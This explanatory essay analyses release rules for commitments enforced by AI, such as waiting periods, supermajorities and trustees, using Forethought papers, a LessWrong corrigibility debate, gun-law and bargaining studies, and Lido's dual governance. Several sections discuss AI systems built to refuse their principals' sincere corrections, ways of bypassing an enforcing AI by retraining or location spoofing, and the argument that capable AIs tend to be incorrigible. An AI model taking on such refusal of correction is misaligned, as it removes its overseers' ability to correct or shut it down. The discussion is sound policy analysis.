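# Revocation mechanisms for AI-enforced commitments: delays, supermajorities and trustee release

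## What an AI-enforced commitment is, and who may release it

An AI-enforced commitment is a rule that people adopt and give an AI system to enforce, even against their own later orders. People already bind themselves when they sign contracts, write constitutions, put money in trust or give a friend their car keys before drinking. These arrangements depend on other people to enforce them, and those people change their minds, retire or lose elections. A very capable AI that reliably follows orders could enforce a commitment much more firmly, because its owners could instruct it to ignore their later orders.

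Whether that would be wise depends a good deal on whether anyone can undo the order, and how hard it is to do so. A commitment binds nobody if its makers can drop it at any moment, but one that can never be dropped may outlast every reason for it. Intermediate designs keep a commitment revocable but make revoking it difficult. They may require a waiting period between asking for release and getting it, a vote by a supermajority (a required share larger than one half), a key split among several holders or left with a third party, or a decision by an independent trustee.

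The AI's principals are the people who adopt the commitment and whose orders the AI obeys. The enforcing AI is the system that carries out the commitment and refuses orders that would break it. The release rule is the set of conditions under which the AI must stop enforcing the commitment. A bypass is anything that ends enforcement without satisfying the release rule, such as retraining the AI until it obeys again.

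Suppose nine people jointly control such an AI and order it to enforce a fifty-year ban on settling other star systems, so that they have time to think first. Settlement could have permanent effects. In *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, published by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, the philosopher William MacAskill points out that if star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, their first holders could in principle keep them indefinitely. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, gives a related example of an event that fixes the future, in which many independent groups send out waves of colonists in different directions and global coordination becomes permanently infeasible. Fifty years seems a short delay by comparison. But in year twenty the nine might learn that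 a rival has already launched, or that Earth is in danger and people need a refuge, or they might answer their questions early. Someone must then be able to lift the ban, and the AI must be able to tell whether whoever tries to lift it is authorized to do so.

### How a release works

A release takes four steps: a request, an identity check, a test of conditions and execution.

The request comes from someone entitled to make it. If three of the nine write "lift the ban", an ordinary obedient AI would treat the message as an instruction, but the enforcing AI treats it as an application and changes nothing yet. Even this step needs some design, because if a new application is allowed every morning, each one is another chance of a mistake.

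In the identity check, the AI confirms that the request comes from the people named in the rule and not from an impostor with a stolen password or a synthetic voice. Over fifty years, it may be harder to determine who those people are, because some of the nine will die. The release rule has to specify whether their seats lapse, pass to heirs or go to successors the others choose. Otherwise, a requirement for "seven of the nine" can't be met once only six are alive.

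The test for whether the release conditions have been met can be mechanical, such as seven valid votes and 180 days elapsed, or a matter of judgement, such as whether the ban no longer serves its purpose. A mechanical test is easy to check, but someone can satisfy it by threatening seven voters. A test of judgement can cope with events that nobody foresaw, but it shifts power to whoever does the judging. If the enforcing AI is the judge, it gains a say in whether its own orders stand.

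Execution is when the AI stops enforcing the commitment, and it can happen in stages. The nine could have the AI permit one uncrewed probe, and only later a fleet. Staging matters here because the launch is the irreversible step, and a designer would want as much time as possible between the decision and the launch.

A revocation mechanism can fail through wrongful release, which lifts a commitment that should have held, or wrongful retention, which keeps a commitment that should have been lifted. Both errors can occur at the same step. At the identity check, for example, a forged vote can free the nine from a ban they still need, while a lost credential can keep them under a ban they don't need.

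### How this differs from law

Law also holds people to rules they have come to dislike, but it is enforced by police officers, clerks and judges, who can ignore violations, reinterpret an old text, or retire and be replaced by people who will. Each of these is a kind of informal release, and it can end a bad rule in practice before anyone repeals it. An enforcing AI could remove most of these informal releases, and people would then have to rely on the written release rule to get out of a bad commitment.

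Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as any human, would make it feasible to build institutions that pursue a fixed set of values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. Their argument has three parts. First, digital error correction and copies in many places can preserve a detailed record of the values, or even a whole artificial mind that holds them. Second, AI workers can carry out the values without the private interests of human staff. Third, an institution with uncontested military and economic dominance could watch everyone else closely enough to stop them from building rival institutions or weapons of mass destruction, or from leaving to colonise space.

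Law has no equivalent of the middle part, because judges have only the text and their own reading of it. AI systems that learn on the job might drift from their original values, so the institution could settle a hard case by starting a fresh copy that has not drifted. It could also brief several such copies in different ways and have them debate the case. It could often reset routine workers to a well-tested state, and use majority votes among many systems to cancel out random drift. MacAskill compares consulting fresh copies to conjuring the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton, asking them what the US Constitution requires, and treating their answer as decisive.

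These are claims about feasibility, and they depend on large assumptions. They assume that AGI exists, that someone has solved the problem of giving it the intended goals (by the paper's own account, nobody had when it was written), and, for the longest spans, that no one can challenge the institution. Nine people whose power could be challenged would enforce a ban much less reliably. But a fifty-year commitment requires far less of the technology than a million-year one, so it can be taken seriously even by readers who doubt the claims about trillions of years.

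An institution can be extremely stable and still let certain people change it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman note that its values could depend on those people's decisions "while allowing for no other route to be changed". That is a release rule, and a good one should leave only one way to change the commitment. The three also allow that almost nobody may want to build an ultra-stable institution around a goal that they themselves could not later change.

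One of their stabilising measures conflicts with this. They suggest that a very conservative institution could keep its AIs away from any input that might make them doubt the original values, and in the extreme case halt progress in philosophy altogether. If release depends on the AI's own judgement, this is likely to cause wrongful retention, since a system shielded from new arguments cannot recognise a good argument for release. A rule that counts votes avoids the problem because the voters, rather than the AI, weigh the arguments.

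Another limit of law is that no higher authority can enforce it against great powers. In Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), Fin Moorhouse considers whether powers such as the United States and China could agree to divide future resources before either knows who will come out ahead. Moorhouse describes two kinds of AI enforcement.

With a self-commitment device, each side hands some of its own decisions to AI systems that enforce the terms even against the side that built them. These systems might retaliate automatically if the other side defects, like the "Dead Hand" mechanism of nuclear deterrence but in proportion to the breach. Or they might be able to damage their own side enough to make defection unattractive. Each side would inspect the other's devices, though Moorhouse concedes that it could be hard to verify that a rival's device does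 what the rival claims.

The alternative is for the parties to jointly build an impartial military, strong enough to deter defection and controlled by AI systems bound to the terms of the deal. A world police force of this kind has never been workable, because the stakes of capturing it would be so high. Moorhouse thinks AI could change that, since the parties would design the controlling systems together and could in principle make them tamper-proof and easy to verify. This may be hard in practice, because capturing the enforcer would still be worth almost any effort, and a release rule is an opening that the builders leave in it on purpose. Moorhouse is fairly unsure whether such a deal could hold, though more hopeful than not, and adds that the people in charge might find the best mechanisms too strange to trust.

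The two designs differ in who has custody. A self-commitment device sits on its owner's territory, among its owner's engineers, so bypassing it is a constant temptation. Neither side alone controls a joint enforcer, and neither can switch it off except under a rule that both accepted.

### The conflict with corrigibility

Corrigibility is an AI's disposition to let its principals correct, retrain or shut it down. Many safety researchers want it because nobody knows how to write all of human morality into a machine, and mistakes are survivable if the machine accepts correction. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) restates a list of requirements that Nate Soares and colleagues drew up in 2015. Among other things, the agent must shut down when someone presses the shutdown button, do nothing to stop people from pressing it, not try to press it itself, and create only corrigible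 sub-agents. An enforcing AI is deliberately not fully corrigible, because within the scope of the commitment it has to refuse corrections that its principals sincerely want.

Nisan, a user of the forum LessWrong, turned the conflict into a short story, *April 15, 2040*, in May 2021. A taxpayer asks an AI assistant for the usual help with dodging taxes. The assistant explains that the tax authority can no longer keep up with AI-assisted fraud and has offered a deal. Taxpayers promise not to cheat, the authority forgives past fraud, and Congress keeps rates reasonable, provided that 90% of the taxpayers in each bracket sign. The taxpayer can't sign and then cheat with the assistant's help, because signing requires the assistant to commit never to break the agreement, "not even if you order me to". Switching to another assistant afterwards won't work either, because the first one has to attach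 a signed copy of this year's return, so the taxpayer signs.

Nisan calls the story a happy one because the deal is fair and leaves everybody better off, but admits not knowing how to define fairness in this setting. An unfair deal would have bound the taxpayer just as tightly, and the story contains no release rule.

In the comments Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for an early design for digital money, objected that this sort of cooperation seems incompatible with corrigibility, meaning that an AI lets a human shut it down or change it. Even an AI that starts out corrigible would have to stop being so before it could enter the agreement. Dai's earlier post *trade or merge?* (2008) suggested that two AIs might do better to create a third AI together than to trade and spend resources enforcing contracts. The later post *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* argued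 that a corrigible AI could seemingly not merge with one that is incorrigible, or corrigible in a different way. If coordination is a large part of what makes an AI competitive, corrigible AIs will lose out to incorrigible ones, and people will feel pressure to give corrigibility up.

Commenters on *April 15, 2040* looked for ways to allow some binding commitments while keeping some corrigibility. One commenter was very nervous about any exception to an assistant's corrigibility, but thought that people should eventually be able to make some hard commitments after long and careful thought. This commenter offered two stopgaps. The first was escrow, in which a third party holds an asset and hands it over only on stated conditions. The third party would be a "dumb incorrigible box" that nobody could argue with, but that would be too simple to do any harm beyond keeping its contents. The second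 was to let the AI make very short commitments, lasting only as long as a single action such as a purchase.

Escrow and short commitments are both sensible, but neither helps the nine much. Escrow can hold money or a key, but it cannot hold the absence of a launch. The nine could post a bond that they forfeit if anyone launches, but that would punish a breach without preventing it. Moorhouse also observes that escrow in general cannot hold wealth that people do not have yet. A fifty-year ban made of one-day promises would need more than 18,000 renewals, and the principals could decline any of them.

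Another commenter proposed keeping the AI corrigible but requiring every human party to the agreement to consent to an override. On this view, corrigibility matters mainly because it lets people correct catastrophic errors, which the parties could still do together. This looks like the best idea in the thread. With two rivals, it fully protects each side against the other and still lets them jointly stop a malfunctioning machine. It works less well for the nine, because one stubborn or missing member could block release forever. Unanimity also offers no protection if something sways all nine at once, such as a shared windfall or a very persuasive adviser.

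A commenter also suggested making the AI corrigible except where an order would break the law, but saw two problems with this. It might give the legislature too much power, and a user might fool the AI into believing it is in another country, much as people now use a VPN. To prevent this kind of bypass, the enforcing AI needs reliable information about its own situation as well as about who is speaking.

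A more basic doubt was that an AI's promise might bind no more tightly than a human's, with penalties for getting caught but nothing to prevent a breach. Making the promise provable is hard because a learning system keeps changing, so a fixed digital fingerprint of it soon goes out of date. One commenter suggested that the developer generate a signing key and keep it in secure hardware, which would record the assistant's current state on request and sign the record. The assistant would still have to commit itself in a way that lets others prove that a program in that state will never try to break the deal. Outsiders would then have to trust only the data centre's administrator not to tamper with the hardware and the developer not to leak the key. That is still a lot to trust, but these two worries about people are more specific than the original worry about the AI.

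All of this assumes that builders can choose how corrigible an AI is. *"Intelligent" (Usually) Implies "Incorrigible"*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that today's companies are unlikely to make AIs whose corrigibility would survive the transition to superintelligence. If so, a release rule is of little use, because the AI would not honour it.

### Who should hold the release power

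The commenters disagreed partly because they had different commitments in mind. People bind themselves for at least three purposes, and each is a reason to give the power of release to a different party.

Sometimes the nine want to guard against their own later weakness. They may expect that, once ships are cheap, they will be tempted to grab stars before anyone else does. Nobody outside the group has a claim on the promise, so the power to release can stay with the nine, but they must not be able to use it while they are tempted. A rule that lets whoever is present end the ban immediately would therefore defeat the purpose. A waiting period leaves the decision to the same people some months later, while a supermajority rule leaves it to most of the group, in case the temptation has reached only a few.

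A commitment can also serve to assure another party. For example, a rival power may have agreed not to build its own fleet because the nine have banned theirs. Even a unanimous vote of the nine, taken calmly after a long delay, would not then justify release, because only the party a promise protects can waive it. The release power belongs with the rival, or with both sides jointly. The commenter who wanted all parties to consent was evidently thinking of this kind of commitment.

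The hardest purpose is protecting third parties. The ban may exist for people who never signed it, including those not yet born, who would inherit whatever division of the stars the first settlers made. The danger is that both signatories might gladly agree to end the ban and split the galaxy between them, so requiring joint consent does not protect third parties. Those who can act for themselves could hold a veto, but someone independent has to act for the rest by a stated standard, which is the usual argument for a trustee.

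Commitments often mix these purposes, and the space ban plausibly has all three. The release rule then needs more than one condition, such as a vote of the nine, the rival's consent and a trustee's finding. Each condition makes wrongful release less likely but adds another party who can cause wrongful retention by refusing, dying or losing a key.

### The case for irrevocable commitments

Some people reasonably prefer to have no release rule at all. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of a proposed arrangement between the United States and China, argues that real agreements, contracts and constitutions exist to limit later bargaining. If a party can reopen everything once it becomes strong, the agreement is just a way to exercise brute force, and nations would be reluctant to sign it.

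Moorhouse illustrates the stakes with two powers that each hold 10 units of resources. One will pull decisively ahead and end up with 10,000, and the other will fall to 1, with even odds for each. Each side's utility is the logarithm of its resources, so a side with probability *p* of winning values the gamble the same as a guaranteed 10,000^*p* units, which is 100 at even odds. An agreement to split the total gives each side 5,000, fifty times as much.

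If one side's chance of winning later rises to 95%, its gamble is worth 10,000^0.95, or about 6,300 units, which is more than the 5,000 it would get from an even split. It starts to prefer the gamble when its chance of winning passes about 92%. If the stronger side can force a renegotiation at 95%, the weaker side can hope for at most 3,700 units and would accept anything above 2 if it had to. Once victory is certain, the winner has no reason to share at all. Both sides can foresee this when they sign, so an agreement that either can drop at will is worth about 100 units to each of them, the same as no agreement, instead of 5,000.

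The same reasoning counts against staged renegotiation, in which the parties agree on terms for perhaps twenty years and promise to talk again near the end. Whoever is stronger at that point sets the new terms, and much of the original gain is lost. Moorhouse adds that both sides may start racing for position as the date approaches, which would make the deal collapse early. However, some parties will sign only if the agreement gives them a way out. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after thirty years, partly because the signatories did not know how much Antarctica's resources would be worth, and Moorhouse thinks this provision is arguably what made the treaty possible.

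The argument from assurance is strong against release by one side but much weaker against release by mutual consent. In the example, the side that has fallen behind would never willingly give up its 5,000 units, so a rule requiring both signatures protects the deal about as well as allowing no release, and the two sides can still end the deal together if it turns out to harm them both. The remaining risk is coercion, because a side with a 95% chance of winning everything has many ways to obtain a signature. If no signature could release the AI, extorting one would be pointless, and this seems the best reason for a weak party to prefer a commitment without any exit.

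But the commitment may have been a mistake from the start. Moorhouse distinguishes regret over a sound decision that turned out badly from regret over a decision that was bad when made. Someone who insured a house that never burned down has lost money but has no grounds for complaint, whereas someone who did not understand what they were signing away made a bad decision whatever the outcome. In the 1990s, the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and new to equity markets, and they sold their vouchers almost at once for trivial sums. A good release rule would free people from decisions like these but hold them to sound ones they later regret. Moorhouse considers letting a future AI model void deals that were ill-conceived when made. He also considers a cruder safeguard, a cap of perhaps 10% on the share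 of future resources that anyone can stake, which would keep the losses from a bad commitment survivable but would not make it revocable.

How strict the release rule should be depends on the price of each error. Let *q* be the chance that a given request for release is justified, *a* the chance that the rule grants an unjustified request, and *b* the chance that it refuses a justified one. If a wrongful release costs *R* and a wrongful retention costs *K*, the expected loss per request is

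(1 − *q*) × *a* × *R* + *q* × *b* × *K*.

Suppose that one request in ten is justified, and that settling the stars too early is a hundred times worse than settling them too late (*R* = 100, *K* = 1). A fairly good release rule, which wrongly grants 1% of unjustified requests and wrongly refuses 10% of justified ones, has an expected loss of 0.91. An irrevocable ban, which grants nothing, has an expected loss of 0.1. On these invented numbers, the nine should make the ban irrevocable. But suppose a justified request might mean that Earth is becoming uninhabitable, so refusing it is as bad as settling too early. Then *K* is also 100, and the expected loss is 10 for the irrevocable ban and 1.9 for the release rule.

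The formula leaves out another reason for strict release rules on the space ban. The nine can repeat a refused request next year, but they may have no way to recall a ship. Other commitments call for easier release. If an AI is under orders to retaliate, the irreversible error is refusing release, because the AI then carries out an attack that its principals have just learned rests on a false alarm.

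## Waiting periods before a release takes effect

A waiting period, also called a cooling-off period, requires only that the principals still want the release when the time is up.

Suppose the nine choose a wait of 180 days for lifting their ban on settling other star systems. When they file a valid request, the enforcing AI notes the date and continues to enforce the ban. They can withdraw the request at any time, and the ban then continues unchanged. On day 180, a window of perhaps fourteen days opens, in which they must confirm the request. If they do, the AI stops enforcing the ban. If they don't confirm before the window closes, the request lapses and they have to start again.

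Because the nine have to confirm, the ban stays in place if they do nothing. Under many cooling-off rules, by contrast, a decision stands unless someone cancels it. Someone in the European Union who buys a coat online has fourteen days to cancel, but the sale stands if the buyer forgets. A state that gives notice of leaving a treaty normally leaves when the notice runs out, unless it retracts. For a ban that guards against a permanent mistake, it seems better for the ban to stay in force if people forget to act.

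A stricter version requires the nine to confirm several times, say on days 60, 120 and 180. This doesn't help against a mood that passes for good, since the last confirmation would catch it anyway, but it helps against moods that come and go. If the nine feel like settling the stars on one day in three, an impulsive request survives one confirmation a third of the time and three confirmations only one time in 27. But each added confirmation is another deadline they could miss. With a 5% chance of missing each one, three confirmations would block 14% of justified requests.

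### How long the wait should be

The best length depends mainly on how fast mistaken wishes fade. Suppose that half of all requests are mistaken and half are justified, and that a mistaken wish is equally likely to fade on any given day, however long it has already lasted. If such wishes last *T* days on average, a share exp(−*D*/*T*) of them survives a wait of *D* days. Let *L* be the loss from a wrongful release and *c* the cost of holding up a justified release for one day. The expected cost per request is

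½ × *L* × exp(−*D*/*T*) + ½ × *c* × *D*.

One more day of waiting saves ½ × (*L*/*T*) × exp(−*D*/*T*) in wrongful releases and costs ½ × *c* in delay. The wait is at its best length when these are equal, which gives

*D* = *T* × ln(*L*/(*cT*)).

With *T* = 5 days, *L* = 100 and *c* = 1, the best wait is 5 × ln 20, or about 15 days, and 5% of mistaken wishes last through it. The expected loss falls from 50 with no wait to about 10. It is roughly 50% higher with a wait of a week or a month than with the best wait, so a designer can be off by a factor of two without doing much harm.

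Getting *T* right matters more than getting *L* right. If a wrongful release is ten times as bad, the best wait grows only to 26 days, while doubling *T* raises it to 23. The odds that a request is justified matter about as little as *L*. If one request in ten is justified, as in the earlier example of the space ban, the best wait is again 26 days. If *cT* is as large as *L*, the best wait is zero, because delay then does more harm than the mistakes it prevents.

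These numbers are probably far too small for the nine. The temptation to grab stars might last a year on average, rather than five days. If settling too early is as bad as a hundred years of needless delay, the formula gives a wait of 4.6 years, and 1% of mistaken wishes would last longer than that.

The model assumes that every mistake comes from a passing mood, that every day of delay does equal harm, and that nobody else reacts to the request. It also leaves out what people learn while they wait, which is a reason to wait longer.

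### Evidence from handgun laws

Much of the evidence on whether short delays prevent impulsive harm comes from American laws that make handgun buyers wait, typically two to seven days, before they receive the gun. Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2017), in *Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths*, compared how gun deaths changed between 1970 and 2014 in states that adopted a waiting period and in other states. They estimated that waiting periods cut gun homicides by about 17% and gun suicides by 7–11%.

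States that choose to adopt a wait may differ from the rest in other ways, so the three also studied the Brady Act, a federal law that imposed a five-day wait on 19 states between 1994 and 1998. They again found 17% fewer gun homicides, along with 6% fewer gun suicides and no significant change in killings by other means. The Act introduced background checks at the same time, and they tried to separate the effect of those checks statistically. The suicide result did not hold in models that allowed each state its own long-run trend.

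The homicide result now looks doubtful. In *State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality*, Schell, Smart and colleagues (2024) used data from 1979 to 2019 and a model chosen by testing candidates on simulated data. They estimated that five years after a state adopts a wait, its gun homicide rate is 0.99 times what it would otherwise have been, with a 53% probability that the wait reduced gun homicides. The model assumes that any one gun law is unlikely to change deaths by more than about 20%, which pulls uncertain estimates towards no effect. Even so, the 95% interval of 0.87 to 1.14 excludes a 17% fall.

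The evidence is stronger for suicide, although Schell and colleagues found only a 2% fall, with a 71% probability that the effect was a reduction. Arnold and Priestley (2025), summarised in ICPSR's *Mandatory gun purchase waiting periods lower suicide rates*, found about 5% fewer gun suicides. Using county records from 1959 to 2019, Hadah, Compta and Saffouri (2026) found a 12% fall in *The Effects of Waiting Periods on Firearm Suicides in the U.S*. They also tested whether longer waits have a larger effect, as the model above implies. Each extra day was associated with 0.74% fewer gun suicides, though the estimate was significant only at the 10% level.

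The 12% figure may be unreliable. When states repealed their waiting periods, gun suicides rose by 4.5% but suicides by other methods rose by 12.6%, and ending a delay in buying guns can't easily explain the larger rise. Hadah and colleagues also report a fall of 14.4 gun suicides per 100,000 among white people but only 0.92 in the whole population. Most Americans are white, so these two figures are hard to reconcile. The researchers advise caution about the subgroup estimates and concede that states may have passed other protective measures at the same time. An effect of around 5% seems a safer guess.

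That is a small share of all gun suicides, but a wait doesn't affect guns that people already own, so the effect on new buyers could be much larger. Arnold and Priestley found the biggest effects in counties at least fifty miles from a state without a wait, presumably because people who live closer can drive across the border and buy a gun there. The nine's wait would likewise achieve little if they could bypass it by getting an unbound AI from somewhere else.

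Researchers know much less about *c*, the harm of making people with good reasons wait. RAND's *Growing Evidence About the Effects of Gun Policies Provides Needed Information* (2020) points out that most studies measure suicide and homicide, and that far less evidence exists on defensive or recreational gun use, partly because nobody collects good data on it.

### Evidence from bargaining experiments

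In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. Responders often turn down low offers, apparently out of anger, although accepting would leave them better off.

A short delay can make people much more likely to accept a low offer in an ultimatum game. Grimm and Mengel (2011), in *Let me sleep on it*, found that responders accepted fewer than 20% of low offers when they answered at once and 60–80% when they answered about ten minutes later. In the working paper (Grimm and Mengel, 2010), 168 students in Maastricht split ten euros in pairs. Everyone filled in a questionnaire, either after the responder had decided or, to create the delay, between seeing the offer and deciding. Nobody accepted an offer of one euro without the delay, and 66% did with it. However, each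 condition had only 42 responders, most of whom did not receive a low offer, so these percentages are based on very few people.

Oechssler, Roider and Schmitz (2008), in *Cooling-Off in Negotiations*, found a weaker effect in a much larger experiment. They ran the game online with 1,250 people and let responders change their answer after 24 hours. The proposer could offer either an even split or two euros out of ten. Among responders who played for cash and got the unfair offer, 42.6% rejected it at first and 39.4% still did a day later. Others played for tickets in a lottery with prizes of 500 euros, and their rejection rate for the unfair offer fell from 27.7% to 20.5%. The second drop was statistically significant, but it was a change from only 31 rejections to 23.

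The two experiments differ in when the delay began as well as how long it lasted. Grimm and Mengel's responders had not yet answered, whereas those of Oechssler and colleagues had already committed to an answer, and people tend to stick with what they have said. A release request is more like the second experiment, because the nine must first declare that they want out and then decide whether to go back on it. A designer should therefore expect a modest effect. It might help to let the nine start the waiting period without voting on the release itself, and to hold that vote only at the end.

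About 7% of responders who received unfair offers never came back for their second decision, and Oechssler and colleagues counted them as keeping their first answer. Under a rule that requires confirmation, their requests would have lapsed after one day.

In both experiments, delay also made people more willing to accept a bad deal. That is sensible when the alternative is nothing, but waiting weakens strong feelings, and a commitment may depend on some of them. Suppose a rival offers the nine a tenth of the galaxy if they drop the ban and let it take the rest. They might refuse in anger on the first day but talk themselves into accepting by day 180.

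### An election between two votes

Sweden addresses people's reluctance to reverse their own decisions by having a newly elected parliament confirm changes to its fundamental laws. According to *Constitutional amendments pending decision*, from the Swedish parliament (the Riksdag), parliament can amend one of these laws only by adopting the same text twice, with a general election between the votes. A simple majority has been enough each time. ConstitutionNet, a site about constitution-making, adds that a third of the members can call a referendum on the pending text, held on election day.

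Denmark also requires two successive parliaments to approve a constitutional amendment, followed by a referendum. Finland normally requires approval by two parliaments, but its parliament can skip the election between them if five sixths of those voting declare the amendment urgent.

The length of such a wait depends on when the next election falls. An amendment that the Riksdag first passes early in a four-year term waits for years, while one passed shortly before an election may wait only weeks, which gives voters little time to notice. In October 2025 the Riksdag took its first vote on a package that would address this. According to the Riksdag's *Enhanced protection of democracy and the independence of the courts*, the first decision would normally have to come at least four months before election day, and the second vote would require two thirds of the members. Since the package is itself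 a constitutional amendment, it could not become final until after the election of September 2026.

It is unclear how much voters decide. The same election came between the two votes on the Riksdag's *Constitutional right to abortion and increased opportunities to limit freedom of association*, which also covers the loss of citizenship. A voter who liked one of these amendments and disliked another had only one ballot, which also had to serve for choosing a government. A referendum would have given voters a separate question, but the Riksdag voted against holding one on the harder amendment rule.

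The nine have no electorate, but they could apply the same principle. If four of the nine members are replaced during the wait, some of the people who confirm the request will not have filed it. This protects against a temptation or friendship that affects the original members, but less against a mistake that everyone alive shares.

### Notice of withdrawal from treaties

States that want to leave a treaty usually have to give notice. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union required six. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a state revoke its notice before it takes effect.

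States sometimes cancel a notice of withdrawal, mostly when the government changes. In July 2020 the United States gave a year's notice that it would leave the World Health Organization. Joe Biden cancelled the withdrawal on his first day as president the following January, with about half the year still to run. The Paris Agreement on climate change also has a one-year notice period, but the American withdrawal from it took effect on 4 November 2020, the day after the election and eleven weeks before Biden took office, so he could only rejoin. The United States gave notice to the World Health Organization again in January 2025, at the start of a presidential term. The same president was still in office when the year ended, and the country left.

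In these cases the wait changed few minds, and the outcome depended on who held office when it ended. Whoever chooses the filing date can often determine who that will be. If the nine rotate their seats on a known schedule, members who want release will file just after a rotation that favours them. In that case, the release rule should require at least one rotation during the wait, regardless of the filing date.

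### Waits that lengthen as people object

A fixed wait is the same length whether everyone welcomes a release or half the world fears it. Lido, a service built on the Ethereum blockchain, instead uses a system called dual governance, in which the wait depends on how many people object.

People deposit ether, Ethereum's currency, with Lido to earn rewards for helping to secure the network, and receive a token called stETH as a receipt. Holders of a different token, LDO, vote on changes to Lido's software. They could vote for a change that harms depositors, who may not be able to withdraw in time. Lido's *Dual Governance 101* says withdrawals can take weeks or months when the queue is long. In June 2025, LDO holders voted to give depositors a way to delay changes. The Block's *Lido DAO votes to enable dual governance, giving stakers veto power* (2025) reported that the vote was nearly unanimous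 but narrowly reached its quorum.

Depositors object by locking their stETH in an escrow contract. The formula that sam, pshe and colleagues (2024), in *Dual Governance mechanism design*, set out makes the wait grow in a straight line between two thresholds:

| Share of all stETH locked in protest | Wait before a change can take effect |
|---|---|
| Below 1% | 3 days |
| 1% | 5 days |
| 5.5% | 25 days |
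| 10% | 45 days |
| Still above 10% after 45 days | No change until the objectors have withdrawn their money |

The last row describes what Lido calls a "rage quit". While it lasts, LDO holders can propose changes but cannot carry them out. They can avoid it by cancelling the disputed proposal during the 45 days. The designers hoped the two sides would use this time to negotiate.

Other rules stop objectors from blocking changes forever. If a protest falls short of a rage quit, it ends with a three-day wind-down, followed by five hours in which pending changes can go through even if more than 1% of stETH is still in the escrow. Runtime Verification, a firm that reviewed the design, proved an upper limit on the total wait in such cases, which is a little over 48 days at these settings. According to Lido's *Guide to Dual Governance*, objectors who leave in a rage quit face a further lock of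 60 to 180 days before they can collect their ether, and the lock grows by 15 days with each consecutive rage quit.

The evidence for these numbers comes from models. Lido's *Dual Governance*, a note on the settings, summarises two outside studies. CollectifDAO simulated depositors with different temperaments and reaction speeds, and found that the lower threshold works reliably between 0.75% and 1.5% and the upper one between 7.5% and 12.5%. Depositors often failed to trigger the longer wait when the lower threshold was above that range, and an attacker needed much less money to paralyse Lido with repeated rage quits when the upper threshold was 5%. The firm 20squares analysed the incentives and concluded that the system mostly works against plainly malicious proposals, but that nobody can be sure it works when a proposal's effects are unclear.

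CollectifDAO also found that, because depositors can withdraw their tokens from the escrow after five hours, an attacker could bribe some of them to leave just before the waiting period ends. It suggested a minimum lock of days, or a freeze on escrow withdrawals for at least the last twelve hours. The same attack would work on any release rule that counts objections at a known time.

For the space ban, release would replace the software change, and the rival power or people who never signed would replace the depositors. A release that nobody minds could take effect in a month, and one that many people fear could take ten years. This is attractive because the delay is longest where wrongful release is most likely. But Lido's long wait exists so that objectors can withdraw their money, after which the change no longer affects them. Nobody could escape the consequences of settling the galaxy,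 so when the longest wait ends, the AI must either lift the ban over the objections or treat them as a veto.

### Where waiting periods fail

A waiting period does not help against errors that persist. Suppose that 30% of mistaken requests rest on a false belief that time does not correct, such as one based on a forged report that the rival has already launched. With the earlier numbers, the best wait drops slightly, to 13 days. At the end of it, 35% of mistaken requests remain, and the expected loss rises from 10 to 24. A longer wait would increase the expected loss further. The nine would do better to publish their reasons when they file, so that others can check them during the wait.

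A waiting period can also be too long for an emergency. If Earth will be uninhabitable in thirty days, a 180-day wait has the same effect as a refusal. Finland allows a faster decision when the vote is nearly unanimous. In Lido, four members of a seven-person committee can declare an emergency, and five members of a second seven-person committee can then carry out pending changes or switch off dual governance. A fast route of this kind needs to be in place before an emergency, because adding one can itself be slow. Sweden's proposal to let parliament give the government special powers in a peacetime crisis, in the Riksdag's *Strengthened constitutional preparedness (KU8)*, had to go through two votes and an election like any other amendment.

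Fast routes also tend to stay in place longer than intended. Lido's was due to expire in June 2026, but *Extend Dual Governance Emergency Protection for one additional year* proposed keeping it until June 2027. The argument for the extension was reasonable, since even well-audited software can have flaws, but the same argument will support another extension next year.

A staged release may be better for the nine. The AI would let them start building a refuge ship on the day they file and require a wait only before launch. If building takes 180 days anyway, the wait would barely delay them.

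But a rival will see a ship under construction. When a commitment exists to assure another party, the wait is that party's warning, and it must be longer than the time the party needs to respond. If the rival needs 120 days to build a fleet, a notice of 180 days leaves it no worse off, but a notice of 60 days gives the nine a two-month lead. Preparation during the wait shortens the effective warning. The United States gave notice in December 2001 that it would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and broke ground on interceptor silos in Alaska within days of the treaty's end in June 2002, which suggests that it had used the six months to prepare.

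The rival may use a long notice period to race ahead or attack while the nine are still bound. Racing is easier to prevent, because if AI systems enforce a ban on each side, the release rule can keep both bans in force until the same day. Preventing an attack is harder, and fear of one may stop the nine from filing even when they have good reason to, which is wrongful retention.

Principals can also defeat a waiting period by filing requests before they want a release. If the nine file a request every month, one is always about to mature, and they can act on an impulse almost at once. North Korea did something close to this. It announced in March 1993 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, then suspended the notice one day before the three-month notice period ended. In January 2003 it declared that it needed only the one remaining day of notice. The other parties have never agreed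 on whether that was valid.

The remedy is to make requests expire and to allow only one at a time. With a 180-day wait and a 14-day window, the nine could then have a mature request at most 7% of the time. If a lapsed request also bars a new one for a year, the figure falls to 2.5%. However, the bar gives someone who has second thoughts a reason to go through with a request they should feel free to let lapse. Lido partly avoids this by lengthening its lock when rage quits are repeated, which penalises repeated use more than a single use.

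The hardest problem may be that people's moods will probably take as long to fade in a world full of AI as they do now, while much more could happen in the meantime. In the model, *T* stays at five days while *c* rises. If each day of delay does ten times as much harm, the best wait falls from 15 days to about three and a half, and half of all mistaken wishes outlast it. At twenty times the harm, the best wait is zero. Capable AI could also make mistaken wishes last longer, since a persuasive adviser can repeat its case every day of the wait.

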